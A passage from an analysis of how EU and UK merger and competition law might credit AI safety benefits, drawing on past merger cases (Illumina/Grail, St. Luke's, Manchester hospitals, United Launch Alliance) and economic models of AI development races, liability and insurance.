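For 10 million customers in a world of 8 billion people, this comes to about one in 160 million. The Commission's rule therefore requires a reduction 800 times as large. If the lab had a billion customers, the required reduction would be only eight times as large, so full compensation matters far less for a product that much of the world uses.

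The companies could also count what customers would pay to protect other people, because the draft includes non-use value. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $10 to each customer for their own protection. If nearly all of them would pay another $40 to protect everyone else, the deal would compensate them in full. Surveys would be a weak basis for the $40 figure, since people often give similar answers about very different small probabilities. The companies would also have to show that the benefit improves competition on quality, price or the like in the EU markets where it arises, and it is unclear which market a lower chance of catastrophe would improve.

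Critics object that full compensation has no basis in EU law. The Merger Regulation lets the Commission consider technical and economic progress if it is "to consumers' advantage". Article 101(3) of the EU Treaty, which covers agreements between companies, refers to a "fair share" of the benefit for consumers. Neither phrase obviously means that customers must get back everything they lose.

The draft's footnotes give the critics some support. The European Commission cited court judgments on the overlap between those harmed and those who benefit, but its only source on fully compensating customers through collective benefits was its own earlier guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

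The preamble to the Merger Regulation supports the Commission, because it refers to efficiencies that counteract a merger's effects on competition and in particular the potential harm to consumers. A benefit that returns $10 of a $50 loss does not counteract the loss in any ordinary sense. The critics' reading therefore looks stronger for agreements than for mergers. Even if the courts adopted it for both, a lab would still have to prove that the deal cut the risk by one in a million.

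### Where AI safety would fit in British guidance

The CMA began reviewing its approach in January 2026, according to its *Draft revised guidance on our approach to assessing merger efficiencies*, and issued the final guidance in September. It kept its existing framework and gave companies more detail about evidence and timing.

A rivalry-enhancing efficiency has to make the merged company a stronger competitor in the market where the CMA fears harm. For example, greater reliability would qualify if it helped two smaller labs, once merged, win hospital customers from a larger one.

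The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers relevant customer benefits only once it has competition concerns. It can then decide not to open an in-depth inquiry because of those benefits. After such an inquiry, they can affect only the remedy, which is how the CMA came to allow a hospital merger in Manchester in 2017. The benefits can arise in any British market, but they must be lower prices, higher quality, more choice or more innovation.

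The beneficiaries also have to be customers. The Enterprise Act 2002 defines these as the merging companies' customers, those customers' own customers, and so on down the chain. If a bank builds its fraud checks on the lab's model, the bank's account holders would qualify. Someone with no link to the lab would not qualify, even if the model's safeguards stopped a fraudster from taking their money.

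A lower risk of catastrophe would have to count as higher quality. The CMA accepts that environmental sustainability can be a relevant customer benefit in some circumstances, and one of its examples is a lower carbon footprint that customers may value. A lab could argue that customers likewise value a supplier whose work is less likely to cause a disaster. The analogy is reasonable in principle, but auditors have established methods for estimating a carbon footprint and none for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

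The CMA is more accommodating than the Commission in one respect, since it does not require precise quantification, which it accepts is often impossible. Besides board papers and budgets, it considers whether the companies delivered similar benefits after earlier deals, and it may consult industry experts and regulators. For an AI deal, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would be an obvious choice. Companies can also commission new analysis for the review, but its weight depends on how well other evidence supports it.

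The CMA also recognises that gains from combining research may take several years, depending on how long innovation takes in the industry. It discounts these gains for the delay. At 5% a year, a $50 benefit five years from now is worth about $39 today. If the harm comes before the benefits, the CMA can treat the loss of competition as temporary and look for a remedy that covers the interval. Allowing more time helps claims based on safety research, but several generations of models may be released in five years, and a method that works on today's models may not work on later ones.

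### Exclusive partnerships under Article 101(3)

Article 101 of the EU Treaty is the main rule for partnerships outside EU merger review. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they meet the four conditions in Article 101(3). Companies judge for themselves whether they comply and must prove it if challenged. An agreement that fails is void, and the Commission can fine the companies.

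Suppose a lab agrees to buy all its computing from one provider for ten years, and in return the provider builds a high-security data centre for the lab's weights. An EU regulation automatically exempts many supply contracts between companies with market shares of up to 30%, but not exclusive purchasing obligations longer than five years. The companies would therefore have to defend the ten-year obligation on its merits.

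The lab and the cloud provider would need to show that the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, and better security could plausibly qualify. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, which again raises the dispute over full compensation. Each restriction must also be indispensable. The provider might not build the facility without guaranteed business, which could justify the lab's promise to use it until the provider recovers its cost, but would hardly justify stopping the lab from running its ordinary work on other clouds.

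The agreement must also not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. No safety benefit can make up for failing this condition. Unlike merger clearance, an exemption under Article 101(3) lasts only as long as the agreement meets the conditions. This is an advantage for the public, because a provider that stopped delivering the promised security could lose the exemption.

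British law has nearly identical conditions, but the CMA applies them more generously to climate agreements. Under its 2023 guidance, when companies cooperate to combat climate change, the CMA counts the benefits to all UK consumers, not just to buyers of the product. This is the closest existing model for crediting a reduction in catastrophic AI risk. Although a lab could argue that the two threats are comparable in scale, AI risk has no equivalent of Britain's legally binding climate target or the agreed ways of measuring emissions.

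### When governments can intervene

National governments in the EU can also block a merger that the Commission is reviewing, or attach conditions to it, to protect interests other than competition. Article 21 of the Merger Regulation recognises public security, media plurality and the rules that keep banks and insurers sound. For any other interest, a government has to notify the Commission and wait for its approval, which can take 25 working days from a complete notification. The Commission has accepted water supply and consumer protection as legitimate interests.

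A government can rely on public security only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Economic advantage is not enough. Its measures must also be proportionate, so conditions are more likely to be allowed than a ban. If an American provider wanted to buy a European lab, the lab's home government might require the buyer to keep the lab's model weights in guarded data centres in Europe. The government would have less freedom to act against a buyer from another EU country, because the Commission does not normally regard such buyers as a security threat.

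A company could also challenge a national government's demand for stricter safety tests by arguing that the AI Act already protects AI safety comprehensively. National governments normally cannot go beyond EU legislation that comprehensively protects an interest.

National governments in the EU can use AI safety as a reason to stop or restrict a merger, but not to allow one that the Commission has prohibited. These powers therefore do not help a company seeking credit for a safety benefit.

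The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers block or impose conditions on acquisitions that threaten national security, and it requires buyers to notify the government of many AI deals in advance. The Enterprise Act also lets ministers clear a merger on specified public-interest grounds even if it harms competition. In 2008, the competition authority saw a realistic prospect that Lloyds TSB's purchase of a rival bank, HBOS, would substantially lessen competition. Ministers cleared the deal because they judged that it would help keep the financial system stable.

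The government added financial stability to the specified grounds, with Parliament's approval, within weeks of the banks announcing their deal. It could add AI safety in the same way, and ministers, who answer to Parliament, would then decide how much competition to give up for it.

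## Earlier mergers in which companies claimed to save lives or protect security

Ministers cleared Lloyds TSB's purchase of HBOS to keep the financial system stable. Other companies have defended mergers on grounds closer to AI safety, arguing that a deal would save lives or protect national security. American authorities and courts rejected such arguments in cases involving a cancer test, a group of doctors and two hospitals. The CMA accepted such an argument from two hospital trusts in Manchester, and the FTC allowed a monopoly in rocket launches after the US Defense Department argued for it.

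### A cancer test that would arrive a year sooner

Illumina is the dominant maker of DNA sequencing machines. It set up Grail to develop a blood test for cancer, reduced its stake in 2017, and bought the company back in August 2021. Grail's test, Galleri, looks for about 50 cancers in people who have no symptoms. Several rivals were working on similar tests, and all of them depended on Illumina's machines. The FTC concluded that Illumina would have strong reasons to favour Grail, for example by charging rivals more, repairing their machines more slowly or giving them new technology later.

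Illumina's chief executive, Francis deSouza, argued that reuniting the companies would bring the test to patients faster "and consequently save lives". The companies' economist, Dennis Carlton, estimated that getting it to patients a year sooner would save between 7,429 and 10,441 lives. The companies valued these lives at at least $37 billion, or about $5 million each at the lower estimate.

In March 2023 the FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to order Illumina to sell Grail, reversing an administrative judge who had dismissed the case. Illumina and Grail appealed the following month, and the commissioners' opinion accompanies their *Petition for Review* (2023).

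The commissioners found that Carlton had calculated only how many lives would be saved if the test arrived a year earlier. He took Illumina's word that it could achieve this, without examining the claim. Illumina relied on one of its executives, who testified that several improvements would together bring the test forward by about a year. Nobody estimated how much of that year would come from faster approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, and how much from insurers agreeing sooner to pay. Grail's former chief executive could offer only his "earnest judgment that it will help". If the number of lives saved rises in proportion to the time gained, bringing the test forward by one month would save roughly 620 to 870 people.

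The commissioners also doubted that Grail needed Illumina's help. Grail had already obtained the FDA's "breakthrough device" designation for Galleri, and had directly enrolled more than ten times as many patients in clinical studies as Illumina had. Illumina had taken only one comparable test through the FDA's premarket approval process, and another company had sponsored the clinical study behind it. Grail could hire consultants, work with a more experienced company, or recruit staff from Illumina, as it had already done. It also had a strong financial incentive to seek early approval. The commissioners concluded that the companies had not shown that "the Acquisition, as opposed to the Galleri test, would save any lives".

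The same distinction applies to AI deals. A lab may have an excellent safety team, but an authority needs to know what the deal would add to that team's work.

Illumina and Grail also argued that their merger would help research, because Grail was too small to pursue every promising project and Illumina could pay for more. This resembles the claim that a cloud provider's money and chips would help an AI lab's safety researchers. The companies' witnesses mentioned possible discoveries about liver disease and Alzheimer's, and one predicted that "sparks fly" when brilliant people come together. The FTC gave this no credit because the companies had not identified specific advances, when they would come, what they were worth or what resources they would require. The resources mattered because scientists who moved to joint projects would have to leave their existing ones. Safety research at an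 AI lab would suffer a similar loss if a merger moved a safety researcher to a product team.

The FTC's economist, Fiona Scott Morton, also estimated how many lives might be saved if Grail's rivals could compete without interference. If they matched Galleri's presence in the market and an innovative test raised the cancer detection rate by 10%, roughly 27,000 more people would live than under Illumina's scenario. With the same improvement in detection, the rivals would need only a fifth of Galleri's sales to save as many people as the acceleration would. Her figure was hardly more certain than Illumina's, because nobody knew whether a rival would produce such a test. But the companies had the burden of proof, and her figure showed that counting lives does not automatically favour a merger. The FTC concluded that competition between test developers would save more lives than letting a monopolist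 capture the market.

An authority could give a similar answer to an AI lab, since an independent rival might invent a safety method that the merged company never would. But patients and insurers will pay for a test that finds more cancers, while an AI lab's customers have little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe.

### The appeal and the European prohibition

In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FTC's rejection of the companies' efficiency claims. It asked only whether substantial evidence supported the agency's findings, and did not decide for itself how many people the deal might save. But it sent the case back to the FTC because it thought the agency had set too high a standard for Illumina's offer to supply Grail's rivals on equal terms for 12 years. The FTC had wanted proof that the offer would fully restore the old level of competition.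 The court said the companies could rebut the case by showing that the offer made the harm less than substantial. Within days, Illumina announced that it would give up Grail.

The European Commission had already prohibited the deal in September 2022. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the Commission decision*, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, agreed that early detection could transform cancer treatment. But contrary to Illumina, she concluded that having more companies race to develop an accurate test would improve the chances of catching cancer early at a low cost.

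Two years later, the EU's highest court annulled the basis of that decision. The deal fell below EU and national merger thresholds, and the European Commission had reviewed it at the request of six countries that could not review it under their own laws. The court ruled that the Commission could not accept such requests. The Commission then withdrew the prohibition and a fine of about €432 million on Illumina (*Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024). Illumina had already spun off Grail in June 2024.

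The annulment concerned only jurisdiction, so no EU court ruled on whether blocking the merger or allowing it would have saved more lives. Under the same ruling, a deal involving a young AI lab with little revenue could escape EU review, as Grail's acquisition should have, unless a national authority has the power to examine the deal.

### American hospitals that promised better care

Illumina could not show that its merger would help patients. St. Luke's Health System, a hospital group in Idaho, came closer to showing this but still lost. In 2012 it bought Saltzer, the state's largest independent multi-specialty group of doctors, which gave it nearly 80% of the primary care doctors for adults in the town of Nampa. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for the local market rose by 1,607 points to 6,219.

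St. Luke's wanted to stop charging for each separate treatment and move to integrated care, in which a team of doctors takes responsibility for a patient's health and the total cost of their care. It argued that this required a large group of employed doctors who all used its electronic records system. The trial judge believed that the merger was intended to improve patients' outcomes and might well do so, but he still ordered St. Luke's to sell Saltzer.

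In *Saint Alphonsus Medical Center-Nampa Inc. v. St. Luke's Health System, Ltd* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld the order. It reasoned that better service to patients was not enough, because the benefits had to show that the merger would not reduce competition. According to a commentary on JD Supra, this means that courts may not balance better outcomes for patients against higher prices for insurers.

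The claim also failed because the benefits were not specific to the merger. St. Luke's had no empirical evidence that it needed to employ more doctors. It could work with independent doctors by contract, and it was already developing a way for outside practices to use its records system.

This ruling is probably the most discouraging of them all for an AI lab. The lab could convince a judge that its merger was sincerely meant to make AI safer and might do so, and still lose. The point about the records system is also awkward for a cloud provider that already rents secure computing to outside labs.

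Penn State Hershey Medical Center and PinnacleHealth, the two largest hospitals in the Harrisburg area of Pennsylvania, had a more mixed case. Together they would have held about 76% of the local market. As the law firm Troutman described in *The End of the Road for Hershey Medical Center's Merger*, they made two claims:

- Hershey was short of beds. If it could send some patients to Pinnacle, it would not have to build a $277 million bed tower, and patients would share in the savings.
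- A larger hospital group would be better at risk-based contracting, in which a hospital loses money if its patients' care costs more than planned. This gives it a reason to keep them healthy.

The trial judge was persuaded by these arguments and refused to stop the merger. The Third Circuit reversed his decision in September 2016, in an opinion by Judge Fisher (2016). The judges were "skeptical that such an efficiencies defense even exists", as the law firm Horty Springer reported in *Fed. Trade Commission v. Penn State Hershey Med. Ctr* (2016). They examined the claims anyway and held that savings on construction could not count unless consumers benefited from them. Both hospitals could also sign risk-based contracts without merging. The market was so concentrated that the benefits had to be "extraordinarily great", so even a sound claim might have been too small, according to the law firm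 Vorys in *Third Circuit Reverses Denial of Preliminary Injunction in Pennsylvania Hospital Merger*. The hospitals abandoned the merger.

The bed tower is a useful comparison for savings on AI infrastructure. Suppose a lab says that a merger would spare it the cost of building its own secure data centre. By the Third Circuit's reasoning, this would count only if customers gained from it, such as through lower prices or a better-protected product. The lab would also need to explain why the public would benefit from having one secure data centre instead of two, just as patients in Harrisburg might have preferred the extra beds.

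### Why Britain allowed a hospital merger in Manchester

The CMA reached the opposite result in August 2017, when it cleared a merger between two public hospital trusts, Central Manchester and South Manchester. National Health Service (NHS) patients can choose where to have planned treatment, and hospitals receive money for each patient they treat. Because the NHS fixed most prices nationally, hospitals competed mainly on quality. The CMA found that the merger would substantially lessen competition in several planned and specialised services, so patients using those services might get worse care.

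British law required the health regulator, then called NHS Improvement, to advise the CMA on the benefits to patients. The trusts set out their case one clinical service at a time, so the regulator could consider for each service whether patients would gain, how soon, and whether the trusts could achieve the same result separately. It accepted several of the claims, including better treatment for people with heart attacks and abnormal heart rhythms. These gains came largely from putting specialists from both trusts on a shared rota, which allowed the hospitals to offer some procedures every day of the week.

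The CMA made its own assessment and agreed that the benefits were substantial. Prohibiting the merger was the only effective way to prevent the harm, but it would also have prevented the benefits. The CMA judged that prohibition would be disproportionate and cleared the merger without conditions.

The circumstances helped the trusts' case. Competition between NHS hospitals was already weak, partly because national policy encouraged them to cooperate, so the merger had less competition to remove. The patients who lost a choice of hospital came from the same population as those who would get better heart treatment. The trusts had no shareholders who would profit from market power. The health regulator that advised on the merger was also responsible for the trusts' finances and performance, so it was not entirely neutral.

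In 2013, however, the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, blocked a merger between public hospitals in Bournemouth and Poole because it did not find the claimed benefits convincing.

Two small AI labs could make a claim like Manchester's if neither had enough security staff to watch for intruders day and night. An expert could examine their rotas and estimate how much faster a joint team would notice a break-in. The labs would still have to show that they could not hire a security contractor instead. If they claimed only that a merger would create a "culture of safety", the expert would have nothing comparable to examine.

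### A rocket monopoly for the sake of national security

In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed to combine their government launch businesses in a joint venture called United Launch Alliance (ULA). Boeing's Delta and Lockheed's Atlas were the only American rockets that could carry the government's medium and heavy satellites, so ULA would be a monopoly. SpaceX, then a start-up that had not yet launched a rocket, sued to stop the venture and failed.

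The Defense Department, the main customer, supported the deal. Its policy was to keep two separate families of rockets, so that military and spy satellites could still reach orbit if a fault grounded one family. But the companies had expected far more commercial launches when they developed the rockets, and it was doubtful that the market could support two suppliers. ULA would keep both families flying while sharing factories, engineers and launch crews. The department also expected a single team with more launches to become more reliable.

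The FTC concluded that ULA would harm competition in government launches. The department answered that the benefits to national security outweighed the harm, and in October 2006 the FTC accepted a settlement that let the venture go ahead. The settlement left the monopoly in place. Its conditions dealt only with side effects that the department thought the FTC could remove without sacrificing the security benefits:

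- ULA had to work with all makers of government satellites on equivalent terms. Boeing and Lockheed also built satellites, so ULA might otherwise have favoured its owners.
- When Boeing or Lockheed offered the government a satellite already delivered into orbit, they had to give other launch companies equal consideration.
- All three companies had to protect confidential information from rivals, and a compliance officer from the Defense Department would oversee them.

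The department got much of the reliability it wanted. ULA reached its hundredth launch in 2015 without losing a satellite. The cost of the monopoly became clearer after SpaceX qualified for military launches that year. In 2016 SpaceX won its first contract to launch a military navigation satellite, for $82.7 million, and an Air Force general estimated the saving at about 40%. It is still unclear whether the decision was right, because nobody knows whether Boeing or Lockheed would have left the market without ULA, or whether a failed launch would have cost more than the higher prices.

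A government could make a similar case for an AI merger. A defence department might want two suppliers of models for classified work and fear that one was about to fail. But in the launch case the American government was the customer, so it would both pay for the monopoly and receive the benefit. Frontier labs also sell to hospitals, banks and millions of individuals. The Defense Department can judge what a merger would do for its own security, but it has no standing to decide that a hospital should pay more for that security.

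### What separated success from failure

| Deal | Claimed benefit | Who supported the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina/Grail | Cancer test a year earlier | The companies' executives and economist | FTC ordered a sale; claim unproven and Grail had other options |
| St. Luke's/Saltzer | Integrated care | The company; trial judge thought it might work | Courts ordered a sale; benefit did not protect competition or need the merger |
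| Hershey/Pinnacle | More capacity, lower costs | The hospitals; trial judge agreed | Appeals court stopped it; consumer benefit unproven |
| Manchester trusts | Better specialist care | NHS Improvement | CMA cleared it without conditions |
| United Launch Alliance | Reliable access to space | Defense Department | FTC allowed it with conditions on conduct |

In both successful cases, a public body with relevant expertise supported the benefit, so competition officials did not have to work out for themselves how to treat heart attacks or how many rockets the country needed. Britain's AI Security Institute could play a similar part for some claims in an AI case. It could test whether the lab's safeguards stop more misuse than the provider's, and whether they still work when the provider adopts them. It would have much more trouble assessing the risk of catastrophe, because there is no accepted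 way to estimate it. The institute would also need some independence from the government's commercial aims, because a safety endorsement from an agency that ministers control is weaker evidence if they want a national AI champion.

Explaining specifically how a deal would produce its benefit also helped, but was not enough by itself. The Manchester trusts cited a shared rota and ULA cited two rockets, while Illumina could not say how it would gain a year. The American hospitals also had fairly concrete plans, involving a shared records system in Idaho and spare beds in Pennsylvania, but their claims still failed. More detail might have made part of Illumina's claim verifiable, but it would not have answered the Ninth Circuit's objection that better care does not restore competition.

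An easier alternative to merging explains more of the failures. Grail could hire its own experts, St. Luke's could sign contracts with independent doctors, and the Pennsylvania hospitals could sign risk-based contracts separately. AI companies, which already sign many contracts with one another, would face the same objection. In Manchester, the CMA accepted that the trusts were unlikely to achieve the benefits on their own. ULA fits this pattern less well, because the government could have paid Boeing and Lockheed separately to keep both rockets available, although it would have had to support two sets of factories and crews. It accepted a monopoly instead, which shows how much the Defense Department's opinion mattered.

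Five deals are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, and the legal setting could account for much of the difference in outcomes. The CMA worked under a law that lets benefits to patients justify a loss of competition. The FTC allowed ULA in a settlement, so no judge had to decide whether national security could excuse a monopoly. If the Manchester trusts had been in Idaho, their merger might have been blocked despite the health regulator's advice, because the Ninth Circuit objected to the kind of benefit as well as to the evidence for it.

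The AI claim most like the successful ones would therefore be quite narrow. Suppose a lab supplies models for military use, foreign spies have repeatedly broken into its systems, and a defence agency that has inspected both the lab and a hosting provider reports that only a merger between them would protect the model weights in time. The agency would have the expertise, and it could explain how the merger would protect the weights and why a hosting contract would not be enough. An authority with the discretion to settle might then allow the merger on condition that the provider keeps serving rival labs on equal terms.

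These cases give much less support to a merger meant to reduce race pressure. In the Illumina case, companies were racing to develop cancer-detection tests, and both the FTC and Vestager regarded that race as the public's best hope of a better test. ULA ended a rivalry, but the Defense Department wanted to keep two rockets available, not to slow their development. None of these authorities credited a benefit from competitors feeling less need to hurry.

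## Economic models of competition and safety

Economists and AI researchers have formally modeled the benefit that none of those authorities credited. In these models, labs cut safety work to beat one another, so having fewer labs usually reduces the danger. In models of ordinary innovation, having fewer companies is often worse, because companies also improve their products to beat their rivals.

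### The race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

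A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε × *s* × *e* / μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals this cost:

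*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but with five the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

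Better information makes this race more dangerous. In the example with two fully hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts corners to stay ahead. But according to a later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a team that overestimates its rival may take more risk than a well-informed one, and a team that learns it is far behind may give up.

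Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

If all labs' capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up. Suppose three fully hostile labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If the two weaker labs merge and together reach 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. This is awkward for merger law because a merger that helps two weak firms challenge a strong one, as Heinz said its merger would, is among the easiest to defend on efficiency grounds.

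### Newer models of the race

Several models from 2026 support the basic result about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even when they expect that reaching their goal would leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

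The same model is relevant to the claim that a cloud provider's chips would make a lab safer. In the model, extra resources always speed up development, but they can reduce the risk if there are few competitors and increase it if there are many.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. The race covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

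| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| All labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

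The formula behind the table shows why the last merger matters most. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by at least:

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, the threshold is 8.3% for three labs and 5.0% for two. For a single lab, the second term disappears and the threshold falls to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule. Merging three labs into two would therefore cut the risk by 22 percentage points, and merging two into one would cut it by another 47.

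Requiring all three labs to use 25% of their computing power for safety, up from 5%, would lower the risk to 53.6%, about as much as removing one lab would. The labs would still race, cutting the computing power they give customers to do so. Slowing just one lab to the pace it would have under this rule would leave the risk at 57%, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that a merger is necessary. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, they hold back without merging, because neither wants to lose its profits and each can respond if the other speeds up. At intermediate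 risk, either outcome is possible.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they only keep pace with safety knowledge. The firms earn more together by holding back only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than 10% a year. Below that level, a merger would do little to slow them, since racing would still maximise their combined profits. A merger is most useful in the middle range of risk, where two firms could hold back but might not trust each other to do so.

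In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, by contrast, ignorance reduces the danger. The results differ because the 2013 teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. The newer assumption seems more realistic, since labs release AI models repeatedly.

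*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led human players to make unsafe choices. A merger that put one lab far ahead could therefore make the remaining labs more reckless.

### Why mergers can weaken innovation

A lab that improves its model wins customers from its rivals. If it merges with one of them, some of the customers it would win already belong to the merged firm, so it has less reason to improve. *Global merger control innovation* (Luca, 2025) reviews economic models of this effect, which generally predict that a merger between competitors reduces their incentive to innovate, especially if they are close rivals. According to Federico, Scott Morton and Shapiro, the incentive falls further when the sales diverted from the merger partner are more profitable.

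In a model by Motta and Tarantino, other firms respond to a merger by innovating more, but not enough to make up for the merging firms' reduced innovation, so total innovation falls unless the merger creates efficiencies. Jullien and Lefouili found conditions under which a merger increases the merging firms' innovation even without efficiencies.

Mergers can also change the variety of research. Denicolò and Polo showed that a merged firm might close one of two overlapping projects but spend more in total on the other. Letina found that mergers reduce both duplication and variety, with a mixed effect on welfare. For AI safety, less variety could be harmful because nobody yet knows which methods will control more capable models.

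The main reply is that companies underinvest in research that their rivals can copy, a problem economists call spillovers. Suppose a safety method costs 10 to develop and is worth 7 to each of two labs. If both can use it once it exists, neither will pay for it alone, but a merged lab will spend 10 to gain 14.

Now suppose the method is worth only 7 to the market as a whole, but also lets its inventor take 5 in profit from the other lab. A separate lab would spend 10 to gain 12, but a merged lab would gain only 7, so it would not develop the method. A merger's effect on safety research therefore depends on whether the research is easy to copy or mainly wins customers from a rival. Basic research on controlling AI systems probably fits the spillover example better than a feature that makes one chatbot more reliable.

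### Does safety behave like quality or pollution?

Buyers pay for quality, but pollution mostly harms people other than the buyer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this distinction to AI accidents. The market gives companies some reason to prevent accidents that hurt their customers, but much less to prevent those that hurt outsiders.

Even for accidents that hurt customers, competition can either improve or reduce safety. If products are easy to substitute, firms may compete hard on safety, and with less competition they may take less care to save money. But customers can reward safer products only if they can tell which ones are safer. Strong competition can also reduce safety by leaving each firm with too few sales to recover the fixed cost of safety research, and by making a good reputation less valuable.

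*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The businesses lose money when the chatbot makes a mistake. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, so a merger between them could reduce safety. The lab may invest too little because the businesses don't pay it for the full benefit. This suggests that safety is a better argument for a deal between a lab and a major customer than for one between two labs, although a contract that paid the lab for extra safety work might do as well. The model excludes catastrophic risk.

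Reliability therefore behaves mostly like product quality, catastrophic risk behaves mostly like pollution, and misuse falls in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have too little incentive to prevent harm to third parties and risk losing market share if they delay a release for more testing. The race argument is most persuasive for harms to outsiders, but reductions in those harms are the benefits merger authorities find hardest to credit.

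### A release that could wait for a test

In a hypothetical example, two labs are each about to release a model and can delay it for a safety test. Skipping the test adds a 2% chance of an accident that would cost society 1,000, so the expected cost to society is 20. The lab would bear only 100 of that damage, so its own expected cost is 2, while delaying would lose it 10 in sales to rivals.

| Situation | Cost of delaying | Lab's expected cost of skipping the test | Decision |
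|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labs | 10 | 2 | Skip |
| Merged monopolist | 1 | 2 | Test |
| Merged firm with a third rival left | 6 | 2 | Skip |
| Separate labs, stronger liability | 10 | 12 | Test |

The merged monopolist tests because its customers have no other supplier and most of them wait. If a third rival remains and takes 6 in sales, the merged firm skips the test, just as the separate labs did. The merger still reduces the pressure to rush, but not enough to change the decision.

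The example shows why the race argument is strongest for mergers close to monopoly, where the harm to competition is also greatest. If the monopolist's higher prices cost customers 30, that loss exceeds the 20 that the test saves society. American law would not credit the safety gain even if it were larger than the loss, because the gain comes from reduced competition.

Liability can lead labs to run the same test without a merger. If the law makes a lab pay 600 of the damage, its expected cost from skipping the test rises to 12. That exceeds the 10 in sales it would lose by testing, so each separate lab prefers to test. The lab must bear more than 500 of the damage, because 2% of 500 is 10. For the merged firm with one rival left, the threshold is 300. A merger could therefore make weaker liability sufficient, but if lawmakers can strengthen liability directly, they can get the same test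 without losing a competitor.

A rule requiring every lab to test would also help, because no lab could win customers by skipping testing. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules for this reason.

Liability works only if a lab can pay. If the lab has assets of 300, it can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most 6 and it skips the test. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In 2025 Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups but would be extremely unlikely to leave Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft unable to pay.

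This gives a large buyer a safety argument that doesn't depend on weaker competition. If the buyer has to pay the full 600, the lab has a reason to test. But a parent company isn't normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so the buyer would have to accept that liability. Compulsory insurance could have much the same effect if the insurer checked whether labs had run the test and charged more to those that hadn't.

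Liability and insurance cannot deal with a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to pay or receive damages. Trout argues that insurance against smaller disasters might still reduce the largest risks, to the extent that the same precautions prevent both. For risks that have little in common with smaller accidents, a binding limit on all labs is a more plausible alternative to a merger than liability or insurance.

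### What the models leave out

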